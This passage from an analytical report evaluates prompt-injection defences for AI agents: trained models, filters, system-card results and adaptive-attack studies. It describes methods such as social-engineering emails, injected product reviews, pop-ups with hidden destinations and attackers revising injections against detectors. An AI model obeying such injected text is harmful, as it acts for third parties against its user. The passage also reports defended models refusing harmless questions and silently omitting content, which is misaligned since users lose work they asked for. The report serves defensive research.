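| | Tasks | 48.5% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
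| Qwen3.8-27B | Attack success | 5.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| | Tasks | 88.7% | 88.7% | 87.3% |

RAISED is clearly more useful on Gemma, but on the other two models SecAlign++ completed at least as many tasks. On Qwen, spotlighting also reached 0.9 per cent and completed 89.7 per cent of tasks, without any training. A developer with a capable model might reasonably try spotlighting first.

A more controlled comparison supports the choice of training target. Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma on the same data with three objectives and tested it on AgentDyn, whose tasks include shopping and sometimes require the agent to follow a third party's instructions. The original model completed 61.7 per cent of harmless tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that to 17.5 per cent, DPO to 48.6 per cent and self-distillation to 55.5 per cent. Attack success was about 2 per cent under all three. Using RAISED's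 own scenarios instead of the shared data raised task completion under self-distillation to 60.0 per cent.

These results cover only attacks written without knowledge of the defended model. The researchers tried an adaptive attack, but its optimiser mostly found nothing to improve on, and they rightly don't count that as evidence of resistance. RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes. If the model would have chosen a poor kettle from honest reviews, the student should choose it too.

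### What laboratories report about their own models

Companies that sell access to large models also train them to resist injections and publish results in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

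Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has the more detailed figures, separated into coding, computer use (operating a screen's windows and buttons) and browsing. For coding and computer use, Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each scenario. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts on each scenario. The table shows results for the models running with extended thinking, in which they write out reasoning before acting.

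| Surface | Safeguards | Opus 4.8: attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8: scenarios with a success | Opus 5: attempts that succeeded | Opus 5: scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | Off | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Probes | 2.09% | 15 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Off | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | 5.11% | 8 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
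| Browser | Off | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser | Auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a result of zero for browser agents with auto mode on. Auto mode combines probes on incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so it works partly by checking the agent's actions.

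With the safeguards off, Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than its predecessor on every surface. But a good result on one surface does not reliably predict a good result on another. Claude Mythos 5, a larger model from the same company, let through 0.45 per cent of attempts in coding and 29.7 per cent in the browser. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser (0.93 per cent) but worse in computer use (2.25 per cent). The effect of extended thinking also varies by surface. Without it, Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable in coding (17.44 per cent) and less so in the browser (17.8 per cent).

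Anthropic has released newer models since July. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September card, reports a further improvement against indirect injection.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Anthropic's card also gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with other developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan and its partners chose attacks that had worked on several models. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test found fewer successes than this formula predicts.

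| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, as reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5. Even if its true rate for one attempt were 0.15 per cent, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2, the formula would give 2.2 per cent.

The attempts aren't independent because some scenarios are much weaker than others. Suppose an attack works 5.6 per cent of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never works in the other 27. The average for one attempt is then 0.2 per cent. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 58 per cent chance in the weak scenario and still no chance in the others, so the average is 2.1 per cent. This spread is hypothetical, but it gives an average very close to the reported figure. Attempts can also fail together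 if they are variations on the same idea.

Anthropic's other tests show the clustering directly. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5 per cent. If the successes had been independent, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. In the browser with safeguards off, attacks worked in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, but in those 11 about 43 per cent of attempts succeeded.

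Clustering helps a user whose agent never meets a weak scenario, but it also means that the average rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can return to it, and the chance of success there is 5.6 or 43 per cent, compared with averages of 0.2 or 3.7 per cent. In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in 150 succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards off, yet 200 attempts were enough to get at least one success in about a third of the scenarios.

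A kettle seller who posts injected reviews loses very little when one fails, and can post on hundreds of listings. Many agents can also read the same review. If 10,000 read it and it works 0.2 per cent of the time, about 20 will follow its instructions on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Anthropic says its tests favour the attacker in some respects. Shade optimises its attacks on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's set-up and is more likely to be detected after repeated attempts. That seems right for an attack on one company's private agent, but it is less reassuring for a popular shopping agent, since anyone can sign up for the same product and practise on it.

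### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

Anthropic's browser result is strong evidence that the attacks in that test no longer work against Opus 5 with auto mode on. The testers' environments were not in the model's training data, and Anthropic chose them so that the agent would always view the injection, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing.

It is much weaker evidence about Opus 5's training, because auto mode would probably have cut the attack success rate to almost nothing even if Opus 5 were less robust. Without auto mode, around 30 per cent of attempts succeeded against both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. With it, one attempt in about 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the reduction comes from the probes and how much from the classifier that blocks tool calls. The probes alone reduced Opus 4.8's rate in computer use by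 less than a third, which suggests that the classifier matters a great deal.

The result also doesn't rule out a low rate of successful attacks. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They aren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger, and the estimate could be off in either direction. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It calls the browser test adaptive, but doesn't state whether the testers could revise their attacks after auto mode had blocked them. Anthropic was still preparing its public bounty for attacks on Opus 5, which would have allowed such revisions, when the card came out.

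Neither browser setting matches what every customer uses, because Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. The rate for customers who leave it off probably lies between 0 and 3.70 per cent.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, averaged over attempts, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. The card doesn't break this average down by surface or give the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked.

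The attacks came from GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker that OpenAI used in training, so Astra may have done well partly because the attacks were familiar. OpenAI made half the prompts in its separate jailbreak tests with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for prompt injection.

Gray Swan's external test is therefore better evidence, and Astra did worse on it. With safeguards on, the attacker had an 8.5 per cent chance of success within 15 attempts. If each attempt had a 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance within 15 independent attempts would be only about 3 per cent, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own.

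Astra's 8.5 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent are not directly comparable because the two companies ran different versions of the benchmark. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the competition that supplied them. Its version was probably harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's card and 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's. Scaling Astra's result by the same ratio would give about 6 per cent, still three times Opus 5's rate, although the ratio may not hold for a different model. Anthropic also ran its models without safeguards in this test, so Opus 5 probably does have an advantage.

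Gray Swan's scenarios include attempts to make an agent carry out unauthorised financial transactions. Both companies average these results with those for data theft, data destruction and system compromise, so neither card shows how often an injection gets an agent to pay.

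## Why injections in web pages and app outputs get past filters

In Dhouib and colleagues' AgentDojo test, some attacks succeeded despite Prompt Guard 2, even though nobody had revised them to get past the filter. The filter probably missed some of them because Meta defines an attack narrowly, and a developer could widen that definition. Other causes are harder to remove because they come from the information a filter receives or from strangers' ability to keep rewriting the text it inspects.

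### The same text in a different task

Suppose a shop emails a customer a link to confirm an order for a kettle. An agent that has just placed the order needs to open the link, but an agent asked only to summarize the day's messages should not. A filter that receives only the email returns the same score in both cases, so no threshold can be right for both.

Hermon and colleagues built this ambiguity into their benchmark by inserting questions into documents. For example, one task is to count the universities in a document, and a university mentioned in the inserted question adds one to the total. It would be wrong to answer the question, but deleting it would make the count too low.

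Most filters decide from the untrusted text alone, according to Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. Their own detector also uses the user's request and the rest of the page. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. For each sentence, the detector combines two embeddings:

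features = E(sentence), joined to E(request + page) − E(request + page without the sentence)

The first part represents the sentence on its own. The second represents the difference the sentence makes to the request and page combined, which should be small for advice about kettle sizes on a page of kettle reviews. A small classifier turns the two parts into a probability, and the software deletes any sentence that scores above 0.5.

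With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the detector cut the success rate of a fixed attack on AgentDojo from 59.6 per cent to zero. On AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and tools absent from the detector's training data, it cut the rate from 50.0 to 3.5 per cent. Removing the user's request from the detector's input raised attack success on AgentDyn to 7.9 per cent and lowered completion of harmless tasks from 36.7 to 28.3 per cent. Removing the rest of the page instead of the request lowered completion to 16.7 per cent.

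Neither removal made much difference on AgentDojo, possibly because the researchers had modelled the training data on the same tasks. Context therefore seems to matter most when the task is unfamiliar. Context also can't settle every case, because users sometimes delegate the decision. If the user tells the kettle agent to follow the shop's checkout instructions, almost any instruction on the checkout page becomes relevant to the request.

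### Persuasive text that reads like ordinary business

Early injections were often bare commands, such as a line added to a Wikipedia article. In March 2026, OpenAI argued that as models got better at ignoring these, attackers turned to social engineering, the kind of manipulation that con artists use on people. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like routine office correspondence about staff changes, but it is meant to make ChatGPT collect an employee's details and send them to an outside address. It worked half the time in a test with one particular user request.

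A filter trained to spot attempts to override instructions has little to detect in an email like that. OpenAI reports that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind, and says this is because lies are hard to detect.

A kettle review might tell shoppers to avoid the 30-dollar model because its maker has recalled it. The agent should follow that advice if the recall is real, but if a rival seller invented it, following the advice gives the attacker what they wanted. The review's wording can be the same in both cases. A filter could look for the recall on the maker's website, but that takes time, and the website is itself untrusted content.

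OpenAI gives no catch rates for the filters it has in mind, so outsiders can't check this part of its argument. It concludes only that filtering inputs isn't enough on its own.

### Information missing from the filter's input

An agent and its filter may receive different versions of the same page. In Brave's test of Tabstack, a human visitor could not see the injected text, but it was in the text the agent read. A filter that inspected only a screenshot of the page would have missed the injection.

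The reverse can happen with agents that work from screenshots, because a screenshot shows a button but not the address it opens. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI, which has 360 page instances based on ten real websites. Half are for computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot and click at screen coordinates. The other half are for browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

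Each page shows a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice and has a button leading to the attacker's destination. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent requested a file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm. Some of the users' tasks involved shopping, but none of the attacks targeted payments.

The table gives results for the computer-use agent. The first column counts only the agent's first click on 52 pages from an older benchmark, where the pop-ups' malicious purpose was explicit in their text. In the last column, an automated attacker could revise each new pop-up for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defence.

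| Defence | Openly malicious pop-ups | New pop-ups, fixed | New pop-ups, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (action check) | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

WARD-2B stopped every openly malicious pop-up but almost none of the new ones, even before the attacker revised them. The new pop-ups hide the destination and are also worded differently, so the table can't separate the effects of these two changes. WARD can also take a page's code as input, yet in the browser-use tests it reduced successful attacks only from 89.3 to 87.0 per cent, so the missing destination may not be the only reason it failed. SnapGuard did much better at first, but nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the image's complexity, which probably has little to do with whether a pop-up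 is an attack.

DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task. Its input included the screenshot, the task, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed click, but not the address the button linked to. It still stopped some attacks, because clicking on an unrelated notice often departs from the task. An action check has an advantage over a text filter only if its input includes the fact that makes the action dangerous.

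Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Successful attacks from the fixed pop-ups fell to zero for both kinds of agent. But when they replaced the attacks with legitimate notices, the retrained detector flagged 38.9 per cent of them for the computer-use agent and 76.7 per cent for the browser-use agent. The original detector had flagged 1.1 per cent. The retrained one had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, as one would expect when harmful and harmless ones look almost the same.

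Across 10 defence configurations for computer-use agents and 11 for browser-use agents, the revised pop-ups succeeded in about 92 per cent of runs on average. This average is weaker evidence against the defences than it looks, because the agent ran on an open model with only 8 billion parameters and the fixed pop-ups already succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with no defence. Revising the pop-ups had a larger effect in individual cases, such as SnapGuard's.

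### Attackers who revise after the defence is fixed

Anyone can publish a web page, and Brave needed only a page of its own to attack Tabstack. Mozilla had fixed the flaw by 1 June 2026, 19 days after Brave reported it. A malicious page owner would not have reported the flaw and could have kept changing the page after the fix.

A filter stays the same between updates, so an attacker can try different versions of an injection until one gets through. Most published tests leave this out and use a fixed list of attacks that predate the defence. Developers may have trained the filter on very similar examples.

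In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, ten for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks, against attackers who could revise their attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

Four of the defences were detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The researchers tested them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. One language model proposed versions of an injection, another scored how close each came to succeeding, and the software used the best ones to start the next round. The attack could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and received the detector's score and verdict after each one. The table compares this attack with a fixed one from AgentDojo.

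| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, revised | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

GPT-5 Mini's results against the fixed attack gave little indication of how it would do against the revised one. The fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a detector, while the revised attack succeeded in three-quarters of scenarios without a detector. The revised attack's success rate was higher with Protect AI, but the researchers left some attack goals out of that test, so the increase doesn't mean that the classifier made the model more vulnerable.

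PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent, so part of its resistance probably came from blocking a lot of text of every kind. The detectors did make attacks harder. Against Gemini, a successful attack took a median of 13 attempts without a detector and between 21 and 46 with one.

Many of the successful injections were not obviously harmful, which fits OpenAI's account. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector couldn't flag them, especially out of context, without raising many more false alarms. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. The researchers consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, since they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

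The researchers also ran a contest with 20,000 dollars in prizes and more than 500 participants. Participants and the software both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the software succeeded in 69 per cent. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent, so the group's perfect score was largely due to the number of people trying. The contest is a poor measure of how much any one detector helps. On five of six models, entries succeeded more often with Prompt Guard than without it, perhaps because people put different amounts of effort into the two challenges.

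Nasr and colleagues skipped AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for agents at the time. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers them with an attack that uses far fewer resources. Its tool has a language model rewrite each injection in a small number of attempts. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0 per cent succeeded after rewriting.

Liu and colleagues used the same tool with six rounds of rewriting and found an average attack success rate of 26.7 per cent against PIGuard. The rate varied widely by application, from 8.6 per cent in the travel tasks to 15.2 in Slack and 56.2 in banking, where it had been zero with the fixed attack. Against their own context-aware detector, the average rose from zero to 8.0 per cent, with a rate of 5.6 per cent in banking. A determined attacker would probably achieve higher rates, since the rewritten attacks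 did slightly worse than the fixed one against an agent with no defence.

Defenders can also prepare for reworded attacks. Liu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the attacks in their training data, then retrained the detector with different amounts of the paraphrased text. At one setting, none of the rewritten attacks on AgentDojo worked, but the agent completed only 41.7 per cent of harmless tasks, down from 57.6 per cent. On AgentDyn, it completed only 3.3 per cent of harmless tasks at the same setting. A milder setting kept the agent more useful but let some attacks through.

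### How closely the tests resemble real attacks

One objection is that a stranger who posts a kettle review, unlike these attackers, doesn't receive a detector's score and may not know which filter the agent uses. Nasr and colleagues' results on MELON, a defence that runs the agent's model twice and compares the tool calls, suggest how much knowing the defence helps. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with full knowledge of its design. Even the less informed attacker could observe the agent's responses, so the test doesn't show how well the attack works without any feedback.

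An attacker can sometimes get feedback without access to the victim's agent. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier can all be downloaded, so an attacker who correctly guesses which one a product uses can practise on a private copy. Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that had succeeded against one agent and tried them unchanged on two others with the same defences. Average success rates ranged from 83.9 to 94.7 per cent. The result may not extend to stronger models, because all three agents used fairly small open models and the pop-ups had already proved effective, but it shows that changing the agent's model does not reliably stop an attack that already works.

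A seller who wants agents to buy a particular kettle also gets crude feedback from its sales. As with Anthropic's tests, the objection therefore applies more strongly to a company's private agent than to a popular shopping agent.

Another objection is that Nasr and colleagues tested models from 2025, while laboratories now report very low attack success rates for their newest ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test from Google DeepMind. In it, 16 attacking agents work in teams, share notes and make up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, they try to get the target agent to make a tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health reading while it books a tutor.

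When the attacker ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a target running on the same model resisted the attack in 87 per cent of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 66 per cent after the full 320. Against the same attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 34 to 10 per cent. An attacker running on an older Gemini model almost never beat Argon within 150 attempts. Newer models are therefore both much harder to deceive and better at attacking.

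Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's external filters for these tests, so the improvement came from the model. They also chose mostly harmless attack goals, and a model might resist an unauthorised payment more strongly than an irrelevant health entry. In one small test with the external defences on, their attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with a limit of 25 attempts. That rate is far below those in the main tests, but the scenarios, attacker and number of attempts were all different, so the filters may not explain the difference.

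The strongest argument for filters is that most real attackers are less capable than these researchers. Google searched the public web for prompt injections and, according to SecurityWeek, found nothing particularly sophisticated. Filters do well against crude attempts. WARD-2B stopped every openly malicious pop-up, and Prompt Guard 2 nearly eliminated the more overt attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark.

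How much a filter helps depends on the agent's model. GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack without one, so a filter added no protection there. A filter would help more with a cheaper model that still follows crude injections, and Liu and colleagues expect many developers to choose such models because the best ones are expensive.

Google also found that malicious attempts had risen by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, and expected them to become more sophisticated. Its findings come from public web pages, so they reveal little about injections in private email or connected apps. Such a search can also count only the injections it detects, and those that read like ordinary reviews are the easiest to miss.

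## What strict filtering costs in lost content and failed tasks

In an invented example, agents read 10,000 pages, 10 of which carry an injection. A filter catches 90 per cent of the injected pages and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean ones. It raises about 209 alarms, of which only 9 (4.3 per cent) are correct. A task that reads 20 clean pages has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

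If 1,000 users each send out an agent that reads 20 such pages, the filter stops about 18 injected pages and raises a false alarm in about 330 tasks. The harm from a false alarm depends on which page the filter blocks. A shopping agent that loses one of 20 pages of kettle reviews will probably still choose a decent kettle, but an agent that loses the checkout page can't complete the purchase.

Filters and defended models are more likely to reject text that resembles an instruction, and a task often depends on such text, for example a shop's request for a verification code. The arithmetic above treats false alarms as random, so an average false-positive rate can understate the damage.

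### Obeying, processing and ignoring

Hermon and colleagues built SecFid, a benchmark that measures lost content, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It tests language models with and without built-in defences, but not separate text filters. The results are relevant to filters too, because a model that ignores suspicious text loses the same content as a filter that deletes it.

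SecFid has 1,168 cases, each with a task, a document and a harmless question planted in the document. The researchers chose the questions so that obeying, processing and ignoring them give different outputs. In the university-counting example, a model that obeys the planted question answers it, one that processes it as data counts the extra university, and one that ignores it gives a total that is one short. In the translation and editing cases, a model that ignores the question leaves a sentence out of its output. Software sorts the translations by comparing them with reference versions, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 90 per cent of a sample of 99.

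Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations, including 15 models, extra reasoning settings for some of them, and eight combinations of a model with a defence. The table shows eight of the 48. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't answer the planted question, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore the question. "Processed" is the share in which the output treats the planted question as data.

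| Configuration | Security | Fidelity | Processed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% | 59.9% |
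| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 94.9% | 84.6% | 75.2% |

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity of all 48 configurations, but it obeyed more than half of the planted questions. The two SecAlign models, which were preference-trained to resist injections, had the highest security but ignored more than a quarter of the questions. Hermon and colleagues describe the results as a frontier and conclude that no configuration achieves both high fidelity and high security.

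The frontier looks less fixed once reasoning settings are included. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting scored 21 points higher on security than it did without reasoning, and slightly higher on fidelity. Across the models the researchers tested at several settings, high reasoning raised security by an average of 12.6 points and lowered fidelity by 0.9. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the frontier may have moved further.

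### What the fidelity score leaves out

Fidelity counts only ignored text as a failure. A model that answers the planted question instead of doing the user's task has not ignored the question, so its fidelity score does not drop. Llama 3.3 70B could therefore score 96.5 per cent for fidelity while processing only 57.1 per cent of the planted text as data.

Refusals and garbled answers don't lower the fidelity score either. GPT-5.4 Mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 90.1 per cent, but 29.8 per cent of its outputs matched neither the answer expected from processing the text nor the one expected from ignoring it. It processed the text in only 46.0 per cent of cases.

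On the stricter count of content processed, SecAlign improved the larger Llama model by 13 points and the smaller one by 17. The real improvement is bigger, because some outputs in the "processed" column also obeyed the question, for example by translating it and then answering it. The undefended 70B model obeyed in 52.2 per cent of cases, so it processed the text without obeying it in at most 47.8 per cent. With SecAlign, it did so in at least 69.4 per cent.

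In Hermon and colleagues' counts, SecAlign on the 8B model ignored the planted question in about 305 cases, and the undefended model had obeyed it in 210 of those. On the 70B model, the undefended version had obeyed more than three-quarters of the questions that SecAlign ignored. Most of SecAlign's lost fidelity therefore comes from ignoring questions that had hijacked the undefended model, and few users would object to that change.

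DefensiveTokens, which adds five special tokens to the start of the input, has a much clearer drawback. In the 594 cases where the undefended 8B model had not obeyed the planted question, DefensiveTokens ignored the question about 47 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for SecAlign. The two defences have almost the same security score, so a developer who looked only at attack success would have little reason to prefer either.

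Models also ignore planted questions more often when phrases typical of attacks surround them. Two-thirds of SecFid's cases include such phrases, and the rest leave the question plain. Averaged over all 48 configurations, models ignored 10.7 per cent of the plain questions and between 28 and 30 per cent of those with phrases meant to override the task. Most honest emails and reviews that an agent reads are closer to the plain questions, so the overall fidelity scores probably exaggerate how much ordinary text a defended model would lose.

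The task also has a large effect. Models ignored 32.5 per cent of the planted questions when editing a document and 12.9 per cent when extracting names from one. A shopping agent mostly extracts details such as prices, sizes and complaints. An agent that forwards a supplier's terms to its user has to keep the whole text, as an editor does.

### Retraining a model to keep the text

If SecAlign's training caused some of the loss, different training might undo it. SecAlign's preference pairs don't distinguish between using the injected text as data and ignoring it. Hermon and colleagues therefore trained the 8B SecAlign model further, on pairs that ranked using the text as data above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it.

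They built 2,894 pairs from the counting, extraction and translation cases and kept all 273 editing cases out of training. On those editing cases, the share of planted questions that the model ignored fell from 53.5 to 16.8 per cent, and the share it processed rose from 43.2 to 80.6 per cent. It answered the question in 0.7 per cent of cases, compared with 1.1 per cent before. The original Llama model, without a defence, had ignored 16.1 per cent, so the retraining removed nearly all of the loss that the defence had added on this task.

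This is good evidence that the losses from strict filtering are not fixed. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the editing cases contain the same kind of planted question as the training cases, and none of SecFid's attackers could revise their text. The experiment also doesn't test whether an attacker could more easily influence a model that has learned to keep suspicious sentences.

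### Content lost from tool outputs

Hermon and colleagues also adapted 252 tool-use scenarios from InjecAgent. In these, a tool's output contains a planted instruction to do something harmful, such as sending private data to an attacker. Obeying it means calling a tool that the attacker controls. The user's task might be to copy a paragraph exactly or count the items in a list, so an agent that leaves out the planted text gets the wrong result.

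The last column of the table shows how often the model left the text out without telling the user, as a fraction of all the times it left the text out.

| Model | Security | Fidelity | Processed | Silent omissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 53.2% | 46.4% | 0 of 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 67.1% | 65.1% | 1 of 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.6% | 70.6% | 6 of 69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 44.0% | 20.2% | 41 of 141 |
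| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 98.0% | 31.7% | 15.9% | 122 of 172 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4% | 40.9% | 22.2% | 55 of 149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 94.0% | 37.3% | 27.4% | 66 of 158 |

The three commercial models never followed the planted instructions, and when they left them out, their output nearly always mentioned the omission. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 53.2 per cent fidelity is therefore less serious than it looks, because a user who reads that the agent skipped a suspicious passage can check it. Many users would prefer such a notice to an exact copy of an attack.

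SecAlign's 70B model silently left out the text in nearly half of all scenarios, which is much worse for the user. But the undefended Llama models also ignored most of the planted text, so SecAlign's training explains only part of its low fidelity. By the stricter count, the larger model processed about four percentage points less of the text with the training than without it, and the smaller model processed about five points more.

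### Position, trigger words and unfamiliar topics

Defences can reject harmless text because they have learned cues that usually accompany attacks in their training data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested three such cues: a late position in the prompt, words common in attacks, and unfamiliar topics. The tests covered versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ and SecAlign, and five separate filters.

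To test whether a question's position affected refusals, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked the model to answer both. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6 per cent of the first questions and 90 per cent of the second. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1 per cent of the first and 89.6 per cent of the second. The effect was smaller but still large for the other two combinations. Llama with SecAlign refused 34.0 per cent of the second questions, and Mistral with StruQ refused 62.2 per cent. The researchers counted a refusal whenever they couldn't find an answer in the output, so the figures include questions that the model skipped.

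The 90 per cent figure for Llama is weaker evidence that position alone can cause a refusal, because its prompt put the second question in the slot that StruQ and SecAlign reserve for untrusted data. Skipping that question was still a mistake, since the trusted instruction had asked for both answers, but it was close to what the training rewards. Mistral's 89.6 per cent is stronger evidence because its prompt had both questions in the instruction slot. In a test with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral's response rate stayed steady throughout, while the StruQ version's dropped sharply from the second question on.

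Tool outputs come after the user's request, so an agent with this bias might neglect them in general, including legitimate ones. However, the study used exam questions and did not test agents.

To test the effect of trigger words, the researchers ran the filters on 113 harmless prompts from NotInject, each containing three words common in attacks. They also ran the filters on the same prompts with those words removed, and on a separate set of ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the share of prompts each filter wrongly flagged.

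| Filter | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns compare the same prompts with and without the three trigger words. Removing the words has the largest effect on Protect AI's classifier, whose refusal rate falls by 30 points, while Lakera Guard's changes by only 11. Li, Yu and colleagues report that trigger words raise refusals by up to 50 per cent, but that figure compares the first two columns for Lakera Guard, where the prompts differ in more than those words. FMOPS and Deepset flag most harmless prompts of every kind, so trigger words are only a small part of their problem.

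Results were mixed when the researchers asked the trained models to judge whether each prompt was an injection. With SecAlign, Llama flagged 15.9 per cent of harmless prompts containing trigger words, up from 7.1 per cent, while Mistral flagged none, down from 2.7 per cent.

The result for unfamiliar topics is the least well supported of the three. The study reports average accuracy on three sets of science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, which have little in common with the defences' training data. Llama's average fell from 31.6 per cent to 12.8 with StruQ and 22.4 with SecAlign, and Mistral's fell from 23.3 to 12.1 and 10.1 respectively. Three of the four averages with a defence match those from the two-question test, so the topic result seems largely to repeat the position result. The study also has no comparison group of familiar topics.

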